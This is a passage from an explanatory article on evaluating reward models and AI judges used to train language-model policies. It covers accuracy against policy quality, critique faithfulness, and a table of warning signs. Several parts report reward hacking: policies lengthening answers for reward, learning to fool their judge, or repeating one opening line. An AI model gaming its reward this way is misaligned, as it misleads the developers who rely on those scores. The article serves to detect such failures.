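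It is weaker evidence that *human* reasons matter, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the reference explanations. For HelpSteer3, it combined the annotators' comments and was told to reach the conclusion most of them preferred, so comments that contradicted their labels would tend to be left out. For the other two benchmarks, it was given only the label and had to come up with reasons for it. Lai and colleagues had people check Gemini's comparisons on 53 examples and found high agreement, with an $F_1$ of 0.90. This tested whether Gemini could tell if two explanations matched, but not whether the reference explanations were good.

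#### Why an inaccurate reward can train a good policy

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, tested accuracy more widely, with 13 reward models and four policies. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and how much each policy improved was below 0.4, and sometimes negative. They used another reward model as the ground truth, so these figures also depend on how that model scores responses.

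The researchers explain this mathematically. Policy training makes a response more likely when its reward is above the policy's current average, and the effect is stronger for responses that the policy already writes often. Scoring a response incorrectly therefore does little harm if the policy rarely writes it or if its score is still below average. A mediocre response that the policy writes often can do more harm, because training can get stuck on it. In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a common mediocre one had 0.8, and all others had −1. The policy first settled on the mediocre response and stayed there for a long time. When the researchers lowered that response's reward to −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

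This makes it harder to judge scores and critiques by the policies they produce. If a policy usually writes clear summaries with the wrong year, rating them 2 rather than 4 could move it towards accurate summaries faster, even if 4 was the fairer rating. A better policy would then show that the 2 was useful, but not that it was the rating the annotator meant to give. Shang and colleagues also tried a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes when the wrongly favoured response still scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, though its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

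Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that more accurate judges of creative writing often trained worse policies. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories than judges that gave only a verdict, but the verdict-only judges trained the higher-rated policy in seven of eight comparisons. One reasoning judge also trained a better policy earlier in its own training, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than later, when it was 82.3%. The two kinds of judge had learned by different methods, so these results don't prove that writing out reasons does harm. The model that rated the policies was also a verdict-only judge, so its ratings may have favored policies trained by similar judges.

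Critiques that support their verdicts don't guarantee a better policy either. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges assess answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria. When judges rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false, their critiques supported their verdicts less often in seven of eight settings, but the resulting policies were better in 10 of 16 comparisons. Putting the verdict before the critique usually improved both, even though a critique written after the verdict can't have produced it.

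These results support testing a reward model's reasons as well as its verdicts, but neither test can replace a trial run. Before choosing a method, a developer should train a small policy with each candidate reward model and have people compare the policies' answers without knowing which policy produced each one.

### Warning signs

Some problems appear before a full comparison is possible:

| Sign | What it suggests | A quick check |
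|---|---|---|
| Rewards follow length | The reward model is using length as a substitute for quality | Pad a response with repetition and see if its reward rises |
| Critiques keep getting longer | Listing more reasons has become a way to earn process reward | Count repeated and false reasons |
| Critiques argue against the verdict | The model learned its reasons and its verdicts separately, perhaps from contradictory records | Hide the verdict and have a reader infer it |
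| Critiques stay the same when the response changes | The model is using stock reasons | Correct a fault and ask for a new critique |
| The policy's gains vanish with another judge | The policy has learned one judge's tastes | Have people compare the outputs |

Length is the first thing to check because it is easy to measure. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. With 50% swapped, it fell to 0.15 as the rewards bunched together, but the rank correlation reached 0.39. The model had learned nothing about quality and was ordering responses partly by length. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a policy got higher rewards from a 7-billion-parameter reward model by writing longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths stable. Longer answers are sometimes better, so the padding check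 is more informative than the correlation.

Editing a response is also a good way to test critiques. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) made small changes to about 1,000 responses so that an important point no longer held, then checked whether the judge's critique changed to match. One judge updated its assessment 64.5% of the time before the researchers trained it to give well-supported reasons and 88.9% afterwards. The share of reasons that didn't follow from the evidence also fell, from 21.5% to 3.3%. With the merger summary, a developer would correct the year and see whether the critique still lists it as an error. The developer should also check the verdict or rating, since a model can change its explanation without changing its judgment of the response.

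A second judge is useful only if it differs from the first. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that a final test becomes circular when it uses the same family of judges that supplied the training reward. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) makes the right check by having GPT-4.1 regrade answers that a DeepSeek model had graded, and the paper's method still came first. Some change in the results is normal, because even good judges differ. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), judges from two companies agreed on 77.9% of the pairs in which both had a clear preference.

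When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare their policies' stories, the verdict-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to support its earlier lead. A second judge can also be fooled by the same tricks as the first. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found this with policies that had learned to fool their judge. Someone should therefore read the outputs. One of Raychev and colleagues' highly rated policies began 94% of its stories with the same line.
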